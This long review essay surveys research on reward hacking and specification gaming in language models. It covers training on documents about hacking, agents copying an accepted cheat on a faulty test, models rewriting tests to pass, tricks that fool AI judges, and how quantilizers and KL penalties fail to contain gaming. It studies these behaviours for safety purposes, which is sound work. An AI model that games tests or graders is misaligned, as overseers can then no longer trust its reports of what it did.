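According to a summary by QUT, an Australian university, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants and asked it to predict how people would respond. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. But predictions can correlate strongly with real rates and still be too high or too low. If the true rates of cheating in three experiments were 10%, 20% and 40%, a model that predicted 20%, 40% and 80% would have a perfect correlation even though every prediction was twice the true rate.

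Games that put self-interest against a common good test levels more directly. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models reproduce people's behavior in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that the match may not last beyond the start of a game. In one of its tests, four players each received 20 points a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every player, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own. People typically begin by giving about half and then give less. Eight of 11 models matched people's first contributions, but none matched their last.

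Bin Tareaf also tested whether models were reproducing published results. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. In a changed version, the player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so it made sense to reject any lower offer. Only one model used 40 as its cutoff, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so current leading models might do much better. The test is still a reason for caution with die-roll tasks, because their results appear in hundreds of papers that may be in a model's training data.

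*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) had each of eight language models play a money-request game 1,000 times. The models' choices differed markedly from people's, and the newest and largest models were not necessarily closer.

Another approach is to train a model on records of what people did. Researchers built Centaur by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. In such a dataset, a behavior should appear as often as it occurred in the experiments, because every choice is recorded once, whether or not it is interesting.

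Even these records would not label gaming. A die-roll dataset, for example, would show that a participant reported a six, but not that they had rolled a two. A model trained on it could still get the overall rate of gaming right by learning that people report too many sixes. But it would have learned how volunteers behave for small sums in a laboratory, which may be a poor guide to how people fill in tax returns. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes that Centaur and similar models simulate people at all, and recommends checking a model against human responses for every new use.

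### The comparison that nobody has made

No study appears to have compared a model's estimate of how common gaming is with both the text rate and the behavior rate. British benefit fraud would be a good first case because researchers have already measured both. An answer of 2% would match the official figure, but the model might only have memorized a government report. If the answer were 25% or 30%, it would be closer to the newspaper rate, but it could also have come from the public's guess, which is 25%.

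A better test would use an audit whose results had not yet been published. Before publication, researchers could ask a model for the rate, and also have it continue a news article and a routine record about the same conduct. They would need at least one field where text overstates gaming and one where text understates it, because in the first field alone, a model that overestimates gaming everywhere would look like one that reproduces its frequency in the news. They would also have to vary the wording. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, swapping the order of two options lowered a model's rate of cooperation by 58 points, which is larger than most of the differences such a study would try to measure.

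## Learning from descriptions of gaming and from examples of it

A corpus contains descriptions of gaming, such as news reports, and examples of it, such as falsified records, but the amounts of each are unrelated. Scandals are overrepresented in text, so a model whose conduct depends mainly on descriptions should game more than people do. Gaming that nobody labelled matters more if the model's conduct depends mainly on examples.

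### Three views of what a model imitates

On the simplest view, a model imitates the acts in its training text. If programmers in a corpus altered failing tests 5% of the time, a model in the same position should do so about 5% of the time, whatever journalists wrote about dishonest programmers. Calling the alteration cheating should not matter either, because the alteration itself looks the same. But some acts are only partly recorded in text. On a safety checklist, "checked" follows every item whether or not the worker looked, so a model could learn to write the word without learning to inspect the item first.

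Another view is that a model imitates storytellers, continuing a document the way its writer would. If so, gaming should be most common when a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller or a scandal report. Kutasov and colleagues similarly explain the model's behavior in the blackmail tests as continuing a dramatic story.

On the character view, a model infers what sort of character is speaking and continues the text as that character would. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions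 of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The character view implies that a single act can matter a great deal, because it is evidence about who is acting. Suppose a model treats the speaker as either a careful worker, who games 1% of the time, or a corner-cutter, who games 60% of the time, and starts with a 5% probability of the corner-cutter. The chance of gaming is then

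0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = about 4%.

By Bayes' rule, one act of gaming by the same speaker raises the probability that the speaker is the corner-cutter to 76%, and the chance of gaming next time to 46%.

| What the model imitates | Text that should matter most | Where gaming should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Records and code in which people game, labelled or not | Tasks that resemble those records |
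| Storytellers | News, fiction and other accounts | Prompts that read like the start of such an account |
| A character | Anything that indicates what the speaker is like, including statements about AI | Many unrelated tasks |

These views can all be true. Marks and colleagues compare a model to an author who has to understand the characters. They also consider that the model may simulate a whole plot, in which a helpful assistant will become corrupted without ever intending it. The setting also affects what a model writes. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's notebook file.

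### Statements that conflict with examples

In an early experiment, Meinke and Evans (2023, *Tell, Don't Show*) tested whether a model would follow descriptions or examples when the two conflicted. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, on example conversations in which an assistant helped with broken objects but refused to give medical advice. They also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations.

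To measure the effect, they compared the model with one that had seen only the conversations:

effect = log [p(help) / p(refuse)] with statements − log [p(help) / p(refuse)] without them.

The average effect was 0.58 nats (natural-log units), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the statements nearly doubled the odds of helping. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from 1% to 3%, but an increase of 0.58 nats would raise 1% to only about 1.8%, and reaching 3% would take 1.1 nats. At either rate, a model that started at 1% would still almost always refuse.

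Larger models were not much more responsive to the statements. In another task, teachers in the examples were 80% male if they came from one continent and 80% female if they came from another, while the statements described the opposite pattern for particular countries. The effect of the statements was 0.31 nats in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 in one with 175 billion. A shift of 0.52 would move a probability of 20% to about 30%, whereas the statements implied about 90%. Most of the effect remained when the statements avoided the words "male" and "female", so the models were doing more than matching words.

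These models are old, and none of the tasks involved gaming. But the experiments showed that a model can change its behavior because of a statement it read in training, even when the examples support the opposite behavior.

### Documents about whether Claude reward hacks

For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Claude as always hacking when it has the chance, and the other described it as never hacking. Both sets used words related to hacking about equally often, so any difference between the models trained on them should come from what the documents claimed about Claude rather than from their subject.

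The "always" documents totaled about 150 million tokens and the "never" documents 92 million. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, three times over, then gave them tasks with a slight temptation to hack. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the response counted as a hack if it exaggerated the features or hid known problems. The models also wrote their reasoning on a scratchpad.

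| Measure | Before | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to overwrite a coding test, Claude Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The models did not adopt the hacking rates in the documents. The documents described rates of 100% and 0%, but the largest model moved only to 9.1% and 3.5%. In log odds, that is a rise of 0.7 nats and a fall of 0.3, similar in size to the effect of Meinke and Evans's statements. The "always" documents also did not increase hacking in one of the models, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest, which often strayed from the task.

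Overwriting the test is the clearest case of gaming in the table, because many of the other criteria were vague enough for an honest answer to meet them. Only the model trained on the "always" documents ever succeeded in overwriting it, in 0.03% of cases. The figures come from models that had since been briefly trained to format their answers.

The "never" documents, whose message was that Claude behaves well, slightly increased the model's reasoning about reward while reducing hacking. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. Codes of conduct and other text that condemns gaming could have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test them.

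The researchers then gave Haiku several kinds of post-training closer to what a real product receives. All of them reduced test overwriting to zero, or so close to zero that the difference could be chance. The rise in deception also disappeared, except under one method, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents. Small increases in the milder kinds of hacking remained, though some of these increases may be noise.

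An effect can also return after it seems to have disappeared. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest and hacked solutions. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

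### Changing what a model reads about AI

Hu and colleagues added their documents in concentrated form at the end of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text throughout pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one version of the text. Other versions included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult decisions and chose either well or badly.

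In the test, the model was placed in the role of an AI and chose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The questions covered deception, resisting shutdown and similar conduct, so the results are evidence about misbehavior in general more than about gaming. The researchers had generated matching documents for the questions taken from articles and podcasts, about 2,800 of each kind per question, but none for the questions taken from textbooks.

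| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

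The columns cover questions that had matching documents, whether or not a given model was trained on them. The post-training figures are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model choose worse actions. The increase from 45% to 51% is weaker evidence because a model guessing between two options would score 50%, and both rates are close to that. There was also no increase on questions without matching documents, where the rate was 40% with or without the added examples.

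After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining even behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. Models trained on such documents only at the end did worse on both sets of questions and stayed worse after post-training, although they were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. For misaligned examples, timing and concentration evidently mattered more than the total amount.

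That is relevant to a natural corpus, where accounts of gaming are scattered throughout pretraining. The harmful effect was smallest in the experiment that most closely resembles this setting.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but used far more capable models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may not generalize from the good conduct of a companion in *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own successor. The targeted documents were also much more similar to the test. They described the situation, the choice and the reason for it, so they were partly descriptions and partly narrated examples.

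OpenAI's follow-up paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, examines the same question in AI agents. In most settings, documents about misaligned AIs improved behavior as much as documents about aligned ones. One interpretation is that both kinds make the relevant concepts more prominent, and later training determines how the model uses them. If so, the amount of text about gaming might matter less than the later training.

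### When a few examples outweigh many documents

Documents have more influence when examples don't determine the right behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

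Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such values hold. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that satisfied the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the cheapest crew did not satisfy the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

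The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Similarly, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of its fine-tuning examples favored the charter.

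The 164 examples contained thousands of times fewer tokens than the documents, but they had three advantages. They came last, had the same format as the test, and were the only examples in which profit and the charter conflicted. They show that behavior can depend on a few decisive examples, but not that each token of an example has as much effect as thousands of tokens of description.

In another experiment, which gives a fairer comparison, the researchers left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. In the 110-billion-parameter model, documents about the charter raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53%. Some of those documents showed dispatchers applying the rules. When the researchers replaced these documents with an equal amount of text that only described dispatchers as following the rules, the gain shrank in both this model and a smaller one. The amount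 of text, the stage of training and the test were the same, so this is good evidence that examples teach behavior better than descriptions do.

### Training on examples of gaming

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of gaming itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the examples in that training set as deliberately written reward hacks. The tasks were harmless, but the trained models also became misaligned in other ways. This favors the character view, because a model that copied only acts would not be expected to behave worse on tasks that offered nothing to hack. However, the result shows the effect of a concentrated set of examples, and few natural texts consist mostly of gaming.

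Models differ in how much they learn from the same examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, the open models Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

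The two models therefore had about the same ability to find a hack but very different inclinations to use one. If each could find a hack about 35% of the time, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the hacks it could find, and Qwen used less than 15%. A corpus with a given amount of gaming will not produce the same rate of gaming in every model.

Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from training on descriptions and reward alone, but EleutherAI's GPT-OSS models learned readily from examples. Both results come from the same model family, so the difference is not simply that one family is more prone to gaming than another. The tests differ, but the contrast fits the pattern in the trading experiment.

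### Copying a cheat that is in view

A model can also pick up gaming from text it is reading, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to treat the test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete.

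Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents running this model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The figures below are Vaid's results from separating the cheat from the approval. They come from different experiments, so only large differences between rows mean much.

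| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Working code for a cheat, with no name attached | 20% |
| No cheat, but a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

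The sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44% without any example to copy, so imitation of acts can't fully explain the cheating. Vaid favors the explanation that acceptance works as permission. Agents often cited acceptance in their reasoning, though written reasoning may leave out the real cause. But an example of a rejected cheat still led many agents to cheat, probably because it showed them a method that worked.

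This copying depended on what the agent could see. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The 94% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of putting one cheat into a corpus.

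Descriptions had a large effect here too. When nothing in the record marked the cheat as accepted, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 64% to 21%. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite such a warning. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

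### How far the evidence can be compared

| Study | What the model read | Amount | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Descriptions of Claude as a reward hacker | 150 million tokens, three times over | Hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% |
| Tice and colleagues | Accounts of AIs choosing badly, throughout pretraining | About 5.5 billion tokens | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% |
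| EleutherAI | Examples of hacks | 371, ten times over | Hacking on new exploits reached about 25% in one model and stayed under 5% in another |
| Vaid | One accepted cheat in the shared record | A few lines of code | Cheating rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 |

Differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent gap in power between examples and descriptions, which is a factor of millions in favor of examples. Vaid's agents read the cheat just before they acted, while the models of Tice and colleagues were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text alongside the added documents. EleutherAI trained and tested on coding hacks, whereas Hu and colleagues trained on articles about Claude and tested on phone reviews.

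The tests also differed in how much incentive there was to cheat. An agent with a faulty test can pass only by cheating, and an example shows it how. Someone writing a phone review loses nothing obvious by being honest. A description would probably have more effect in a task with no honest way to pass.

Even with these caveats, examples seem to affect behavior more than descriptions do. The main evidence is the matched comparison by Baines and colleagues. Descriptions appear to affect what a model says more than what it does. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the "always" documents increased reasoning about reward about 15-fold but only doubled hacking. In the trading experiment, the model kept endorsing a charter it had mostly stopped following.

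All the descriptions of misconduct in the table are about AIs, but most writing about gaming is about people. The views differ on whether this matters. If a model imitates acts, an accountant's false invoice should affect its behavior regardless of who wrote the invoice. On the character view, the invoice's effect depends on how closely the Assistant resembles an accountant. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant draws heavily on human characters, citing a Claude model that promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. But they also expect a model that has learned that the Assistant is an AI to draw on AI characters, and they recommend adding better ones to the training text. In that case, a few thousand papers about reward hacking could affect the model's behavior more than millions of articles about fraud.

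None of these experiments tested that. A suitable experiment would train models on equal amounts of four kinds of text: descriptions of people gaming, descriptions of AIs gaming, false records written by people, and hacked code written by AIs. It would then give every model the same tasks, including some that resembled none of the four kinds of text.

### Gaming that training rewarded

A model may also game because reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so. The rate of gaming in text then matters less, since training can turn something the model almost never does into something it nearly always does. Khalifa and colleagues separated the two sources with a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

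They first rewarded eight models for passing the test, but only two learned to hack. For the others, they collected solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. This is a small-scale version of unlabelled gaming. The filter kept the false solutions because it relied on the same check they had already beaten.

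Fine-tuning on these solutions left the models with hacking rates close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, to 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. Neither the examples nor the reward was enough alone to make this model hack often. In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, even the combination did not lead to frequent hacking.

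The examples also influenced which hack Qwen2.5-7B used. It almost always rewrote the test to pass any answer. A smaller model that had learned to hack from reward alone changed the target number in the puzzle instead.

A small calculation shows why a minor effect of text can still matter. Suppose a model hacks with probability q, and hacking earns D more reward on average than an honest attempt. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with learning rate η,

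rate of change of q = ηD × q²(1 − q)².

When q is small, growth is slow, and the time it takes to reach 50% is roughly proportional to 1/q. Starting at 9.1% instead of 4.7%, the two rates Hu and colleagues found, would cut that time almost in half. Real training methods follow different formulas, but Jose and Stastny found that models were faster to learn hacking after reading documents written in favor of it. Text may therefore affect how soon rewarded gaming appears much more than how common it eventually becomes.

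Once training has rewarded gaming, instructing the model not to do it may not stop it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned to exploit its grader did so 49.8% of the time under the instructions it was trained with and 53.6% of the time under instructions that forbade it. Both rates reflect what the grader rewarded rather than how often people game.

What a model learns about itself from being rewarded for gaming depends on the context. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way learned to hack but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Without the prompt, learning to hack clearly increased misalignment, as MacDiarmid and colleagues also found. The character view explains this difference, because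 hacking with permission is poor evidence of a dishonest character. The view that models imitate only acts does not explain it, since the acts and rewards were the same in both cases. However, documents presenting hacking as acceptable did not give the same protection as the prompt.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that character explains everything an AI system does. Reinforcement learning has produced expert chess and Go players from networks never trained on text, so it can create goal-directed behavior without a character to imitate. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to give more opportunity for such behavior, but they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

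## What a wrong frequency does to a system held to human-like actions

For a system that searches hard for the highest score, gaming may be the easiest way to get it. Some proposals try to prevent this by keeping the system close to what people would do. The safety of this approach depends partly on how often gaming occurs in whatever the system is kept close to, so an error in that frequency carries over into the safety argument.

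### The quantilizer

The simplest proposal to analyze is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes its score.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that at random. If the task is to make a program pass its tests and q is 0.2, the system could draw 1,000 attempts from the base distribution, keep the 200 with the highest expected scores and submit one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

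The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that survive had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. All the others have dropped to zero, apart from any action on the boundary, which keeps part of its share. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

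Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base. The main attraction of the idea is that this holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If each act of gaming counts as a harm of 1 and each honest act as 0, and the base games at rate p, then the quantilizer games at a rate of at most p/q.

The table applies this, with q = 0.2, to the opening section's 10% behavior rate and the two illustrative text rates, 0.2% and 92%.

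| Gaming rate in the base | Guaranteed ceiling | Actual rate if gaming always outscores honesty | Actual rate if honesty always outscores gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 92% | None | 100% | 60% |

With a base rate of 92%, the formula gives 460%, which guarantees nothing. Honest actions make up 8% of the base, so they can't fill the top 20% even if they all score higher than the gaming actions.

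The quantilizer reaches the ceiling when every gaming action outscores every honest one. This may not be unusual, since people game checks because it scores well. Suppose 10% of the attempts to write a program rewrite the tests and always pass. If 30% of the honest attempts also pass, then 37% of all attempts pass, and a random choice among those will be a gaming attempt 27% of the time. If the problem is so hard that only 2% of the honest attempts pass, all the gaming attempts fall in the top fifth and make up 50% of it.

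Lowering q improves the score but weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.01, even a base rate of 0.2% allows gaming up to 20% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may seem to help until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

In long tasks, the increase in probability can compound. If a system quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.2, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely. A ten-step fraud that occurs once in a billion tries under the base distribution could then occur about once in 100. Ranking whole sequences limits the factor to 5, but the system has to generate and compare complete plans.

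Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which a maximizer achieved by falling over. On the true objective, the quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in two, so much of the protection seems to have come from the human examples. As Carey states it, the guarantee also depends on those examples, because it assumes that the demonstrators' average unmeasured harm is at most some number k. The quantilizer's average can then be as high as k/q.

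### Which frequency counts

Nobody has a complete list of what people would do in every situation, so a practical quantilizer would probably use a language model as its base. Then p is the rate at which the model games in a given situation, and this rate may differ from both the behavior rate and the text rate.

Evidence that people rarely game therefore doesn't establish that the system is safe. If 2% of people pad a certain kind of expense claim but the model pads 15% of them, the ceiling at q = 0.2 is 75%, not 10%. Evidence that text is full of cheating doesn't refute the proposal either. A model could predict fraud in nine newspaper articles out of ten and still fill in nearly every form honestly. Both kinds of evidence help to predict p, since training text affects conduct, but p still has to be measured.

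Unlabelled gaming makes the measurement harder. In the earlier ambulance illustration, gaming was visible in 1% of monthly returns, but services doctored 10%. A model that learned from those returns might reproduce the doctored figures. An inspector reading its output would measure 1% and calculate a ceiling of 5% instead of the correct 50%. If an inspector recognizes only a share s of the gaming, the true ceiling is 1/s times the calculated one.

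The inspector could also remove whatever gaming they recognize before the system ranks the actions. Removing 90% of the gaming from a base with a 10% rate would lower the rate to 1.1% and the ceiling to 5.5%. The remaining gaming would be what the inspector missed, and it might well score near the top.

### Penalties for drifting from a base model

Developers more commonly stay near a base model by adding a penalty to reinforcement learning. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains, this training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of mismatch from the word-frequency tests, here between the new model's outputs and the base's. Training then maximizes

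average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model),

where a larger β holds the model closer to the base. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). If gaming earns D more reward than honesty, it follows that

odds of gaming after training = odds in the base × e^(D/β).

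This has the same form as the formula for the text rate, so if the training text makes the base model's odds of gaming ten times too high, the odds after training are also ten times too high. With D/β = 3, training multiplies the odds by 20. A base rate of 0.2% becomes 3.9%, 10% becomes 69%, and 92% becomes 99.6%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief that the reward updates, and under this interpretation a wrong frequency is an error in the prior.

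Unlike the quantilizer, the penalty sets no fixed ceiling on the rate of gaming. If the reward for gaming is large enough compared with β, gaming approaches 100% from any starting rate above zero. A developer could instead cap the total KL divergence from the base. Making an act certain when the base gives it probability p takes ln(1/p) nats, which is 6.2 nats at 0.2%, 2.3 at 10% and 0.08 at 92%. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 never moves more than ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from its base.

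The KL divergence is also an average, so it allows a tiny chance of extreme outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are too common, a model can get unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so this may not be a problem at present. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, can rule out unlimited reward. In its strictest form, the Rényi divergence limits how many times more likely any single output can become, as a quantilizer does.

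Results in practice are not encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at all of them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty.

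### Actions that people never take

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that an agent can stay close to a model of people without staying close to people. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it one chance in 1,000. The model is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure. An agent that copies the model exactly receives no penalty, even though it sometimes takes that action.

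They argue that an ideal imitator has to leave such chances open. For every theory of how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until something new happens and then predicts relentless pursuit of reward. Past data fit both theories equally well, so the imitator can prefer the ordinary one only because it is simpler. If the stranger theory takes ten extra bits to describe, it keeps at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that small weight. More data of the same kind helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring.

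To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

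Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the model's frequency was too high for a reason unrelated to reporting bias, since the behavior almost never occurred in either life or text.

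Most of the penalty came at the start, because after a few silences the base model gave further silence a higher probability. The penalty for gaming could fall in the same way. In the earlier example of a speaker who might be a careful worker or a corner-cutter, the first act of gaming had a probability of 4%, and after it the next had a probability of 46%. Making the first act certain would add a penalty of 3.2 nats, and making the second certain would add 0.8.

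The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports only parts of the argument. Silence is also a mild failure, and Mixtral is an old model. Imitation may be no less reliable in new situations than the reward it is meant to restrain, since the reward has to extend to them too. That counts against relying on reward alone, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. The objection is not to imitation itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute several arguments that an AI trained only to imitate people would threaten human extinction.

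As a remedy, they propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never overstates how likely a person is to do something, so an agent held close to it is held at least as close to people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

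Even a perfect version would not eliminate gaming, because people sometimes do it. The frequency of gaming in behavior would matter again, but a budget of 10 nats would still let an agent always do anything that people do on more than one in 22,000 occasions.

### Sampling the model's own rate

Researchers can measure p directly by giving the base model the same openings the finished system will face, in situations where gaming is possible, and counting how often it games.

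In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often a small model's answers matched known tricks for fooling an AI judge, before reinforcement learning with the judge as the only source of reward. They sampled the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, eight times on each of 21,845 mathematics problems. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers, about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 tricks, such as answering with a single bracket. In control runs without added tricks, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps, even with no drift penalty.

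They then added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning examples at different rates. Exploitation followed in 12 of the main runs, all on hard problems. In all 12, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest value of

model's rate of using the trick × judge's rate of accepting it.

The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the trick in six runs, and the model's own rate alone did so in two. A low rate of gaming therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on the check. In some runs, the model later replaced its first trick with one that the judge accepted more often, so the starting rate predicts how exploitation begins better than how it ends.

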